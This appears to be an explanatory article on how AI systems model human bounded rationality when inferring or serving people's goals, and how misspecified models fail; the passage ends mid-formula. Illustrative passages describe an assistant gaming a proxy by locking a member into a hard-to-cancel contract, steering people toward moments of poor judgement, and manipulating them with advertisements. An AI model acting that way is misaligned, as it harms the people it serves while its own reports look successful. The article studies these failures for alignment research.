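# Models of human bounded rationality and social norms in an AI's objective, and what happens when they are wrong

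## Where a model of the human enters an AI's objective

An AI system that acts on someone's behalf needs an objective, a rule for ranking the outcomes it could bring about. Designers can write that rule by hand, have the system infer it from what people do and say, or tie it to what people are able to achieve. The last two methods rely on a human model, which is a set of assumptions about how people choose, including how much they know, how often they make mistakes, and how much they conform to others' expectations. Researchers in machine learning, economics and cognitive science study how to write these assumptions down and what an AI will do when they are false.

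An AI assistant that manages a household's subscriptions must decide whether to cancel a gym membership that its holder has not used for two months. If the member no longer cares for the gym, cancelling saves them money. If they still want to go but fail to each evening because they are tired, cancelling takes away something they want, and a reminder or a training partner would serve them better. The attendance record is identical in both cases, so whether the assistant interprets it as a preference or a lapse depends on what it assumes about how this person's attendance reflects their wishes.

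### Basic terms

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, the member's policy might give a one-in-twenty chance of going to the gym on a weekday evening. A *reward function* is a rule that scores outcomes and represents what an agent wants, so an evening of exercise might score above an evening on the sofa. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) needs only the coarser notion of a *goal*, which it represents as the set of states of the world in which the goal counts as attained. "Fit by the summer" is a goal in this sense because the member either attains it or doesn't.

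The *human model* is the AI's assumption about how a person's behaviour depends on their goals, beliefs and situation. *Value learning* is any method by which an AI infers what people want from what they do or say. The best-known method is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which uses a human model to search for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy that scores well on a given reward function. In the gym example, if the human model assumes that people always do what they judge best, the assistant infers that the member prefers the sofa and that it should cancel.

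*Misspecification* means that the true process behind the behaviour differs from every process the model allows. This is worse than a wrong estimate. Suppose the assistant's model assumes that people slip at random, at a rate the assistant learns from data. More evidence will correct a wrong first guess at the rate. But if a gym member slips only after long working days, no single rate fits, and further months of attendance records will make the assistant surer of a wrong answer. Models also commonly miss change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several earlier methods for modelling people's errors assume a fixed human policy, whereas a new gym member may still be finding out whether they like the gym. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) doubt that anyone could realistically build a behavioural model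 free of misspecification, except possibly in narrow domains. Designers therefore need to know how much error a given use can tolerate.

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they desire. In 1998, Stuart Russell framed the problem of inferring an agent's objective from its behavior for machine learning. He and Andrew Ng developed it in 2000 on the assumption that the observed agent acts optimally. Later work in the same decade replaced this assumption with Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are more likely but not certain. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then modeled the observer and the observed as partners in one game. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human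 Power*, stopped trying to guess people's actual goals.

### Interpreting, predicting and assessing capability

A human model can serve three purposes in the gym case. It can help interpret past behaviour, such as whether the empty record means that the member does not want to exercise. It can predict responses, such as whether the member will go, ignore the reminder, or switch reminders off if the assistant sends one at six o'clock. It can also help assess capability, such as whether a member who wanted to be fit by the summer would manage it, given how tired they are after work. An assumption that serves one purpose may be useless for another. The assumption that the member skips nineteen evenings in twenty predicts tomorrow evening very well, but it leaves open what the member wants and what they could do with some help.

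Inverse reinforcement learning relies on interpreting human behavior. Skalse and Abate distinguish two purposes for which the accuracy of that interpretation matters to different degrees: imitating a skilled demonstrator and learning what a person prefers. A reward function that misstates the person's motives is acceptable for the first if the imitation comes out well, but not for the second. Learning a preference is also different from serving it. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that infers that a person wants coffee in the morning should fetch coffee for them, not start wanting it itself.

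An *assistance game* closes that gap by design. In this game, an AI acts for a person whose reward function it must infer. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows at the start what earns it. The AI still has to interpret the person's behavior, but it also has to predict it, because the value of the AI's action depends on what the person does next. For example, a reminder is worth sending only if it gets the member to attend. The person may also behave differently because the AI is there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that standard inverse reinforcement learning is the AI's best response to a person who acts as if the AI did not exist. They also show that such a person is in general not playing the best joint strategy, since giving up some reward to teach the AI can lead to more reward overall. A member who knows that the assistant reads the attendance record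 might attend once just to keep the membership.

Heitzig and Potham's objective, human power, is based on what people are able to achieve. Their AI forms no belief about which goal a person has, so it doesn't infer their wishes from their behaviour. For each goal the person might have, it estimates how likely they would be to attain it, and it prefers situations in which people could reliably attain many goals. It still needs a model of the human to predict how the person would probably behave given each goal, including the errors they would make. In the gym example, the assistant would estimate how much the membership improves the chance of getting fit for someone who wants that, and how much the fee reduces their chances of attaining other goals they might have. If the model predicts that the member is so listless that they would never go even when they wanted to, the membership adds almost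 nothing and the assistant has little reason to keep it.

An experiment in the computer game Minecraft gives some evidence that the jobs are distinct. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help a player build a house whose plan only the player could see. Their assistant learns to predict the goal and the player's next action separately, and uses both predictions in planning. Training it required a stand-in for the human player, and they compared eight. Two came from reinforcement learning and treated people as near-optimal builders. Three copied recorded human actions, and three combined this copying with planning ahead.

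The near-optimal models predicted human actions badly and built far too fast. After three minutes, one had finished 79% of the house, while people had finished 25%. The best copying model predicted individual actions more accurately than any other, but its small errors compounded, and after twenty minutes it had built 71% of the house, compared with 95% for people. The best combined model predicted individual actions slightly less accurately but built 91% of the house. Assistants trained with the combined models seemed to do best overall. Choosing a human model by predictive accuracy alone would have meant choosing a copying model, which understates how much people can get done. The evidence is limited to eighteen recorded episodes from five people, and the assistants were ranked by tests with other simulated players, but it suggests that a model can predict individual actions accurately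 without accurately predicting progress over a whole task.

### Errors that an AI predicts with and errors that it optimises

Some systems use a human model only to forecast what a person will do. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) considers a robot moving near a walking person, with a human model that gives the probability of each of her possible movements. The paper treats the model's rationality parameter as a measure of confidence in the model. When the model explains her movements poorly, the robot can lower the parameter, which spreads the forecast over more possible movements and gives the robot reason to keep its distance. The paper assumes that the person does not react to the robot, so the robot cannot lead her into situations where the model is least accurate. The robot will still tend to choose routes that the forecast wrongly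 shows as clear, but it can detect the mistake within the next second by observing her.

When the error is in the AI's objective, an option can score highly either because it is good or because the model of the human overrates it. The AI looks for the highest score, so the harder it searches, the more often it picks an overrated option. Later observations may never expose the error, because the AI judges success only by that score.

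Suppose the assistant has 100 possible arrangements for the gym membership and scores each by its value to the member. It scores 99 of them correctly, at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 99. The last is a three-year contract that renews automatically and has a cancellation form that is hard to find. Hardly anyone cancels it, and because the human model treats continued payment as a sign of satisfaction, the contract scores 100 although its true value is 0. Someone who used these scores only to predict the value of an arrangement picked at random would be off by one point on average. Now suppose the assistant draws several arrangements at random and chooses the one with the highest score.

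| Arrangements compared | Average score of the choice | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 75.8 | 72.8 |
| 9 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| 20 | 96.2 | 76.2 |
| 50 | 99.0 | 49.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

The scores are the same in every row. More search helps at first and then does harm, while the assistant's own figure keeps rising. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports this rise and fall, with high probability, across a wide range of environments and pairs of true and proxy rewards, where a proxy is a measure that stands in for the real objective. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the law as an amplifier of misspecification and describes several mechanisms behind it. One is selection, since the highest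 of several noisy estimates is too high on average, even if the errors are unbiased. An AI could use Bayesian reasoning to discount its best-looking options, but the right discount depends on how the errors arise, and an AI with a misspecified human model is wrong about that. In another mechanism, strong optimisation pushes into extreme conditions where the old correlation no longer holds, often with little warning.

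A proxy can fail without extreme conditions, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy can already be badly wrong among familiar outputs, and that optimisation can exploit the error by concentrating on the outputs where the proxy is wrong. Self-renewing contracts, for example, are common.

How much harm the errors do depends on how they are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the true goal plus an error. When the errors are normally distributed, the effect is very weak. If very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal, then among the top-scoring options a higher score goes with a lower true value. The gym example turns out so badly because its one error is rare and very large.

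Many errors, however, do little or no harm. If the assistant had overrated the three-year contract at 60, a full comparison of all 100 arrangements would still have picked the best one. An error of that size can do harm in a system that learns by small adjustments. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that learning can stall near a bad option if that option starts out more probable than the best one and its score lies between the system's current average and the best score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that training a language model towards a score that equals true quality never lowers average quality, however strong the optimisation, though the same training can amplify the error when the score is wrong.

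It also matters which wrong human model the designers choose. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) paired simulated people, who were still learning which of several options gave the highest reward, with assistants trained for a different style of learning. An assistant trained for people who usually take the option that looks best, and otherwise pick at random, helped every suboptimal learner in the test. One trained for people who follow the Gittins index, a mathematically optimal rule for exploring, made results worse in every case. Designers who cannot get the human model right may therefore still be able to choose which way it errs, and in this experiment the harmful error was overestimating people's skill.

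An AI that can change a person's circumstances may also steer them into situations where it overestimates their rationality. Heitzig and Potham (2025) let the assumed level of rationality vary between situations, and they note that this gives the AI an incentive to choose situations where the level is higher. If the estimates are correct, this is welcome. For example, the assistant would raise the question of the gym on Saturday morning, when the member has slept. But if the assistant overestimates how clearly people think late at night with a phone in hand, it will favour that hour, because a person it believes is thinking clearly counts as able to attain more goals. Heitzig and Potham also warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models, especially in the part that describes human behaviour.

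Their protection comes partly from soft maximisation, in which the AI chooses higher-scoring actions more often but does not always take the highest-scoring one. This limits how strongly the AI exploits the model's errors, but does not correct them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that, for proxy rewards in general, optimising less does not repair an unreliable reward. An assistant that stopped at nine arrangements, the best row of the table, would still sign the member up for the three-year contract about one time in eleven.

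## Ways to describe limited human rationality mathematically

*Bounded rationality* means choosing with limited information, time and thought, and so not always choosing the best option. An AI can use this idea in a calculation only if its model of humans turns it into probabilities of actions. The simplest way is to assume that people are right more often than wrong and that their mistakes are random. More elaborate models include a cause for the mistakes.

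### Boltzmann rationality

Under *Boltzmann rationality*, people choose better options exponentially more often than worse ones, but not always. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls it the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning. Its formula is

P(a) ∝ exp(β·Q(a))

Here *a* is an action open to the person, P(a) is the probability that they take it, and Q(a) is its value to them, including its later consequences. The function exp raises the number e, about 2.72, to the power in the brackets. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the probability of each action is its exp(β·Q(a)) divided by the sum of exp(β·Q(a)) over all available actions. The *rationality parameter*, β, measures how reliably the person picks better options. When β is 0 they choose at random, and as it grows they get closer to always choosing the best option.

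Suppose an evening at the gym is worth one unit more to the member than an evening on the sofa.

| β | Odds of gym against sofa | Chance of going |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% |

Only the gap in value matters, so adding ten units to both options doesn't change the probabilities. A gap of three units at β = 1 gives the same 95% probability as a gap of one unit at β = 3. As Pitis points out, choices reveal only the product of β and the scale of the values, so a claim that someone's β is 3 is meaningless unless it also specifies the unit of value.

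The formula goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Pitis shows that the exponential follows if the odds also depend only on the gap in value. Suppose a gap of one unit always gives odds of r to 1, the gym is worth one unit more than a walk, and a walk is worth one unit more than the sofa. The odds of the gym against the sofa are then r × r, and these must also be the odds for any gap of two units. Adding gaps therefore multiplies odds, and if better options are always more likely to be chosen, only an exponential function does this. The argument needs at least three options, because with two, many other formulas satisfy Luce's condition.

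Information theory leads to the same formula. Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. Among all the ways of choosing that achieve a given average value, the Boltzmann formula has the highest entropy, so using it assumes nothing about the person beyond how well they do on average. Economists have also derived a formula of this type for people who must put effort into getting the information they use to decide.

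This agreement between separate derivations makes the formula a natural starting point, but it is not evidence that people choose this way. Pitis offers the axioms as rules for how an artificial agent should choose, and notes that Luce's condition fails when some options are near-duplicates. If the gym and the sofa are equally attractive, the formula gives the gym a 50% probability. If the designer lists "sofa with television" and "sofa with phone" as separate options, that probability drops to 33%, although nothing about the member has changed. Economists handle this with a nested model, in which the person first picks a group of similar options and then one option within it. The designer's decision about which options count as similar then becomes part of the human model.

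A more damaging limitation for value learning is that the formula makes the best option the most likely one whenever β is above zero. A gym member might be better off going but go only one evening in twenty. If the gym is the better option, the formula cannot predict attendance below 50% at any such β, so a model fitted to this record will assign the sofa a higher value, by 2.9 units if β is 1. The formula also treats each evening's choice as independent. If the gym is one unit better and β is 1, the chance of at least nineteen sofa evenings in twenty is below one in a billion. Real people often have such runs because the cause of one evening's mistake is still present the next evening.

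### Mistakes that have a cause

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) kept the exponential formula but changed the values that go into it. Its simulated people judge options by what they believe, which may be false, and give extra weight to the present. A reward that arrives after a delay of d counts for 1/(1 + k·d) of its full value, where k measures impatience. Economists and psychologists call this *hyperbolic discounting*.

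Suppose the sofa gives the gym member an immediate benefit of 6 units, and exercise gives a benefit of 10 units the following day. With k = 1, the member values the sofa at 6/8 = 0.75 and exercise at 10/9 ≈ 1.1 when planning a week ahead, and so plans to go. When the evening comes, the sofa is worth 6 and exercise is worth 10/2 = 5, so the member stays at home. The same reversal in favour of the sofa happens every week.

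How a person acts under present bias depends on whether they foresee it. A "naive" person expects to keep to the plan, while a "sophisticated" one predicts the change of mind. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with two people looking for somewhere to eat. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and stops there instead. Beth has similar preferences but predicts the temptation and takes a longer route. An observer who allows for present bias can infer from Alice's path that she values the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them. Beth's detour is harder to interpret if it passes a closed noodle shop, because she may be avoiding doughnuts, or she may want noodles and not know that the shop is shut.

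In another of their examples, a person eats doughnuts on two occasions out of three and goes to the café once. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café. This is weak evidence, but the probability rises if the observer starts out thinking that random choice is less likely. Under a model without present bias, the person is inferred to prefer doughnuts and the café visit is treated as noise. The researchers also showed Alice's or Beth's path to 120 people, who had already seen two earlier walks that suggested a liking for the café. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. This supports the model as an account of how onlookers explain behaviour, but it cannot show that the onlookers are right, because Alice and Beth are invented and have no real preferences.

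People also go wrong because they stop planning too early. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who plans ahead until they reach a limit, carries out the partial plan, and then plans again. The limit varies at random and is usually moderate, because very long plans take too much effort and very short ones are of little use. In the paper's example, a player in a maze wants a blue gem. The player uses up their first key on a door that leads closer to the gem, without seeing that they needed to collect two other keys first, and gets stuck. Under a model that assumes competent planning, it is hard to explain why anyone who wanted the gem would do this. The limited-planning model still identifies the blue gem as the goal, because a player who searched only a few moves ahead for a way to reach it would open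 that door.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their method with inverse reinforcement learning on a range of planning problems. Their method inferred goals more accurately, from both failed and successful attempts, and often needed far less computation because the observer doesn't have to work out the best plan for every possible goal in advance. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) uses a later version that combines both kinds of limit. In the model, the person searches a limited number of steps ahead, then applies the Boltzmann formula to the resulting values. The search limit accounts for short-sightedness, so β only has to account for the remaining randomness.

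In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2024), Athul Paul Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Jacob Andreas estimated the planning budget from data. Their method predicted or explained navigation routes, people's utterances and moves in human chess games at least as well as Boltzmann models did. The estimated budgets also correlated with independent measures of skill and task difficulty. This is some evidence that the budget captures a real feature of the person, whereas a fitted β can reflect any kind of mismatch between the model and the behaviour.

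Other mistakes begin before planning, when a person fails to notice something. In Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, a simulated driver first picks which objects to keep in mind and then plans perfectly for that simplified scene. Keeping an object in mind takes mental effort, so an object is worth attending to only if ignoring it would lead to worse driving. Habits of attention also affect which objects the driver picks. A driver from a warm region may have learned to disregard ice. In a small grid world, the best route avoids both patches of ice. A driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice crosses one patch, and a driver with a strong bias crosses both and risks sliding into parked cars.

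The researchers then tested whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could account for such a driver by assuming different preferences. They gave it the true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, extra randomness, and a different weight on the future. The real driver had used two icy gaps about equally often. The fitted imitation drove more erratically, mostly used only one gap, and sometimes failed to reach the destination. So in at least some situations, no reward function within the range they tried could reproduce the behavior of someone who drives over ice because they haven't noticed it.

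Banerjee and colleagues could often recover the attention biases from driving records. Across 1,000 simulated drivers in the grid world, they recovered the biases about ice and traffic cones well, but did worse on parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that nearly all the drivers paid attention to parked cars whatever their bias, so their driving revealed little about it. In a realistic driving simulator, about twelve minutes of driving per simulated driver was enough. However, every test used drivers simulated with the same model that the method assumes, and the method was given their goals. Nobody has yet shown that it works on human drivers whose goals are uncertain.

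Each of these models requires the designer to know what kind of mistake to look for. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan assume only that a person's mistakes are consistent over time. They apply the exponential formula to whole policies instead of single actions. A person is more likely to have a good policy than a bad one, but sticks to whichever they have. Suppose a gym member either always goes after a tiring day or never does, and always going is one unit better. At β = 1, the model starts with a 73% chance that the member always goes. If the member skips the gym after one tiring day, the model predicts that they will skip it after every later one. The ordinary Boltzmann model would still give a 73% chance that they go the next time.

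Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, where it predicted human play and worked with human partners about as well as models trained by imitation, using far less human data. Its remaining weakness is the starting assumption that a policy becomes exponentially less likely as the person's reward from it falls. The model therefore initially treats persistent, serious mistakes as almost impossible, though these are the mistakes an assistant most needs to recognise.

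### Habit and deliberation

Heitzig and Potham proposed a more general form in 2025. With probability ν the person follows a default policy, which stands for habit and social convention, and otherwise they make a Boltzmann choice:

P(a) = ν·P₀(a) + (1 − ν)·P_β(a)

P₀ is the default policy and P_β is the Boltzmann formula. If ν is 0, only the Boltzmann formula remains, and if ν is 1, the person acts entirely out of habit. Like β, ν may vary with the situation and the goal. Because the default policy can contain any pattern, the mixture can represent mistakes that consistently go in one direction, but it doesn't explain them. Someone has to supply the default policy, and Heitzig and Potham count it among the few parts of their model that depend on knowing what things mean to people, not just how the world works.

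Habit and deliberation can also combine by degrees. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, assume that moving away from the default takes effort, which the person weighs against the gain. The result multiplies the default probability of each option by an exponential of its value:

P(a) ∝ P₀(a)·exp(κ·U(a))

U(a) is the value of option a to the person, and κ has the same role as β. If the default policy gives all options equal probability, this reduces to the Boltzmann formula.

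The choice between the two forms greatly changes what an AI expects of people. Suppose the gym member's default is to go on 2% of evenings. In the mixture, the member acts on habit 96% of the time and otherwise deliberates with β = 1. In the effort model, κ = 1. When the gym is one unit better than the sofa, both forms predict attendance on about one evening in twenty, so the attendance record provides little evidence for one over the other. Their predictions differ when the stakes are higher, for example after a doctor's warning.

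| Advantage of the gym | Boltzmann choice alone | Mixture with habit | Effort to leave the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 73% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 units | 95% | 6% | 29% |
| 6 units | 99.8% | 6% | 89% |

In the mixture model, the habit's influence doesn't depend on the stakes, so the member can't start going to the gym much more often unless something lowers ν, such as a reminder that makes them stop and think. In the effort model, a strong enough reason overcomes the habit. An assistant that assumes the mixture model would look for ways to interrupt the habit, while one that assumes the effort model might make the gym more rewarding. To find out which model is right, an assistant needs to observe the member in situations where more depends on the choice.

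Zhu and colleagues apply their formula to people who review an AI's suggestions, such as changes to a computer program. They assume that the default leans more towards rejection the further a suggestion departs from the current version, because large changes are harder to check. In one of their settings, the person accepts 62% of changes of size 1, which bring a gain of 1, but only 18% of changes of size 3, which bring a gain of 3. An assistant with a plain Boltzmann model would take a rejection of the larger change as a sign that the person disliked the result.

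In this model, an assistant can still learn from rejected suggestions. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, a person will probably reject the suggestion that reveals most about how hard they find checking. In simulations, an assistant that planned with this in mind did better than assistants that ignored the difficulty of checking or sought only immediate acceptance, as long as checking was the main obstacle. They have not tested the model on people.

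### Several behaviours from one value of β

So far the value of each option has been a fixed number. In a problem with several steps, the value of going to the gym tonight depends partly on whether the member will keep going, which in turn depends on how valuable they find it. There is more than one way to resolve this circular dependence.

Heitzig and Potham give a very small example, which fits the gym. At each step the person can carry on, which earns one unit and leaves the same choice open next time, or quit for good, which earns nothing then or later. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by 1%. Write p for the probability that the person carries on. Carrying on is then worth 1 + 0.99p + (0.99p)² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99p). Quitting is worth 0. The Boltzmann formula therefore requires

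p = 1/(1 + exp(−β/(1 − 0.99p)))

with p on both sides. At β = 0.275, three values of p satisfy this equation: about 73%, about 85% and almost exactly 100%. Heitzig and Potham report the three solutions as roughly 52%, 59% and 72%, but those figures do not fit their equations. Even a person who ignored the future completely would carry on 57% of the time at this β, so 52% is impossible. Their main point holds all the same. For β between about 0.07 and 0.29, the model allows three different behaviours from the same person.

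The solutions work like self-fulfilling expectations. At β = 0.275, a person who expects to give up before long values going tonight at only about 3.6 units, and so carries on only 73% of the time. A person who is sure of continuing values it at 100 units and practically never quits. The solution at 85% is unstable, because a slightly higher expectation leads up to 100% and a slightly lower one leads down to 73%. The person's expected total reward, including future rewards, is about 2.6 units under the lowest solution and 100 under the highest. An AI that estimated β perfectly could therefore still misjudge that total by a factor of almost 40.

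Small errors in β can matter just as much. A program that looks for the answer by starting at β = 0 and gradually raising β would follow the lowest solution until that solution disappears at β ≈ 0.29. Its prediction would then jump from 79% to nearly 100%.

Heitzig and Potham suspected that experts already knew of such cases but had not found a simple published example. Asadi and Littman had described one in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016). It has two solutions at the same β, and when they ran a standard learning algorithm on it, the estimates bounced between the two and never settled. They proposed a different way of averaging the values of the options, which always leads to a single solution. The matching rule for choosing actions still has the Boltzmann form, but its β varies between situations.

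When future rewards are discounted, Pitis obtains a single solution for every β by adding a bonus for having a choice. The bonus equals the entropy of the person's choice divided by β, so it is large when several options are about equally attractive. In the gym example at β = 0.275, the single solution is close to 100%. For an artificial agent, Pitis treats the bonus as a design decision about whether the agent values its own ability to choose. Adding the bonus to a human model makes a factual claim about people, which would need evidence.

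By 2026, Heitzig and Potham were assuming that the world never returns to an earlier state and eventually ends, so one can work out the values backwards from the last step and get only one answer. They had also stopped prescribing a formula for human choice, and instead took as given some model of how people behave for each goal. If the gym example had a last evening, the member would go with probability 57% on that evening, and the probability would rise towards 73% for earlier evenings. Both working backwards and the bonus for choice remove the ambiguity, but working backwards selects the pessimistic solution for what the member can achieve, while the bonus selects the optimistic one.

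### Models learned from human choices

A designer can train a model on records of what people do instead of choosing a formula. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Marcel Binz and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a large language model further trained on data from 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and over ten million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing cognitive models. It also stayed accurate when the researchers changed a task's cover story or structure.

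Critics doubt that this accuracy makes Centaur a model of how people think. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Sabrina Namazova and colleagues examined whether it could stand in for human participants. They accepted that it predicts choices well, but found that the behaviour it generates on its own differs systematically from human behaviour. Predicting one choice at a time is easier because the model is given the person's real earlier choices, so its own mistakes don't affect later predictions. The best copying model in the Minecraft experiment had the same weakness.

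Accurately predicting what people do is not enough to determine what they want. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. Heitzig and Potham's objective also requires predicting how a person would act if they had goals they have never pursued, and records of choices made under a single goal provide little evidence about that.

Language models also have an implicit model of human behavior that nobody designed. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu et al., 2024) compared predictions from several leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with a large set of human choices between gambles. The predictions followed expected value, the sum of each payoff weighted by its probability, more closely than people's real choices did. When the models instead inferred what someone wanted from what they chose,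 their answers closely matched those of human participants, who also tend to assume that other people act rationally. Because people make the same error, they may overlook it when judging whether a model's interpretations sound sensible.

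## Why behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make

Suppose an assistant records a gym member's evenings for several years and finds that they choose the gym over the sofa 73% of the time. Under the Boltzmann formula, this rate implies only that β multiplied by the difference in value between the two options is about 1. The same rate could therefore come from someone who strongly prefers the gym and has a low β, or from someone who slightly prefers it and has a high β.

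| β | Value of the gym to the member | Chance of going |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 unit more than the sofa | 73% |
| 2 | 0.5 units more than the sofa | 73% |
| −1 | 1 unit less than the sofa | 73% |

A person with a negative β tends to choose the options they want less. This is far-fetched as a description of someone's whole life, but it can fit a habit they wish to break.

The assistant's best action depends on β. If one unit is worth €10, a fee of €7 per visit is worth paying at β = 1 but not at β = 2. At β = −1, the assistant should cancel the membership even if it is free. A longer record would not help determine β, because it would only confirm the 73%.

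### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. They then assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, which is the best behavioural evidence possible. The observer can therefore predict every action, and only has to work out which planner and reward function produced the policy.

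Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. For any reward function, some planner turns it into the observed policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and output that policy anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be. They also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the AI does, under some reward function that fits the evidence it will fall short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

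When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*. They construct absurd explanations that are very short. One is that the gym member wants nothing and follows a fixed routine. Another is that at every moment they want exactly what they are doing and never make a mistake. A third is that they always want to avoid what they are doing and do it by mistake every time.

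A program for any of these needs only a description of the policy and a few extra lines. The true explanation cannot be much shorter, because applying its planner to its reward function also produces the policy. The absurd explanations are therefore always close to the shortest possible length. The true explanation also has a reversed version of similar length, in which the person wants the opposite and their planner pursues the opposite of whatever they want, as in the small example of β = −1.

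The last part of the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that any explanation people would accept as reasonable is considerably longer than the absurd ones, because it must describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to specify how large this effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people given a well-known puzzle about gambles disagreed about which answer was rational. A reasonable explanation therefore has to include judgements that the behaviour does not contain.

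### How much depends on the premises

The conjecture matters because, under a standard preference for simplicity, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability. If the reasonable explanation is 100 bits longer than an absurd one, the observer will effectively rule out the reasonable one.

But a brain may contain something like goals and a planning process, and the shortest program for a person's behaviour may work by simulating them. The true explanation could then be the shortest, and the absurd ones would need extra code to repackage the policy. If that code added 20 bits, simplicity would favour the true explanation by about a million to one. This is consistent with the proven part of the argument, which shows only that the absurd explanations are at most a fixed amount longer than the shortest one. The explanation that reverses both the planner and the reward is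 harder to dismiss, because the reversal might add only a few bits.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character and every other explanation is extremely long. Their result covers "reasonable" languages, which can express a few basic operations briefly, such as applying a planner to a reward or reversing its sign. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. A designer could choose a language in which humanlike planners have short descriptions, but this would build in untested assumptions about people.

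Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising programs that take a long time to run does not rule out the explanation that a person wants nothing and follows a routine, because such a person is as quick to simulate as the routine itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three absurd explanations above, but not a combination that uses one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

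The AI Alignment Forum post *preferences as an instinctive stance* suggests why simplicity is of limited help. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described how people attribute beliefs and goals to others to predict them. The post argues that people attribute preferences for a different purpose, to find out what others want and help them get it. All the explanations that fit a complete policy make the same predictions, so better prediction cannot be a reason to choose between them.

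Even if the assistant asks the member what they want, it has to assume that the member is sincere and understands their own wishes, because an answer is also behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

Evidence about a person's internal reasoning is more promising than behaviour alone. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob is playing as if his is stronger. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and think her cards are good enough to beat him. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that he will. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it estimates her chances of winning from her cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are good or when they are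 bad.

This works only if the variables in the program mean what their names suggest. Brain states have no such names, so translating them into beliefs, preferences and biases would need further assumptions. In an online exchange with Armstrong, the researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether even a perfect model of the brain would help without a way to make that translation.

An AI can also create the ambiguity. Suppose the assistant shows the member manipulative advertisements until they buy a premium plan. The member may be rational and now want the plan, or their wishes may be unchanged and the advertisements may have overridden their judgement. Both explanations fit the member's behaviour before and after the advertisements, but the first makes the assistant look successful.

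Yet people judge what others want all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and suggest looking for the smallest sufficient set. Several research groups have since shown how much an AI could learn from behaviour under particular assumptions about people.

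### Observing the same wishes in different circumstances

Even if the observer knows exactly how a person makes mistakes, behaviour in a single environment does not reveal their reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider a person who follows the Boltzmann formula with a known β and places a value on having choices, as in the version Pitis uses. They show that the following reward function fits the person's behaviour:

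r(s, a) = (1/β)·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)]

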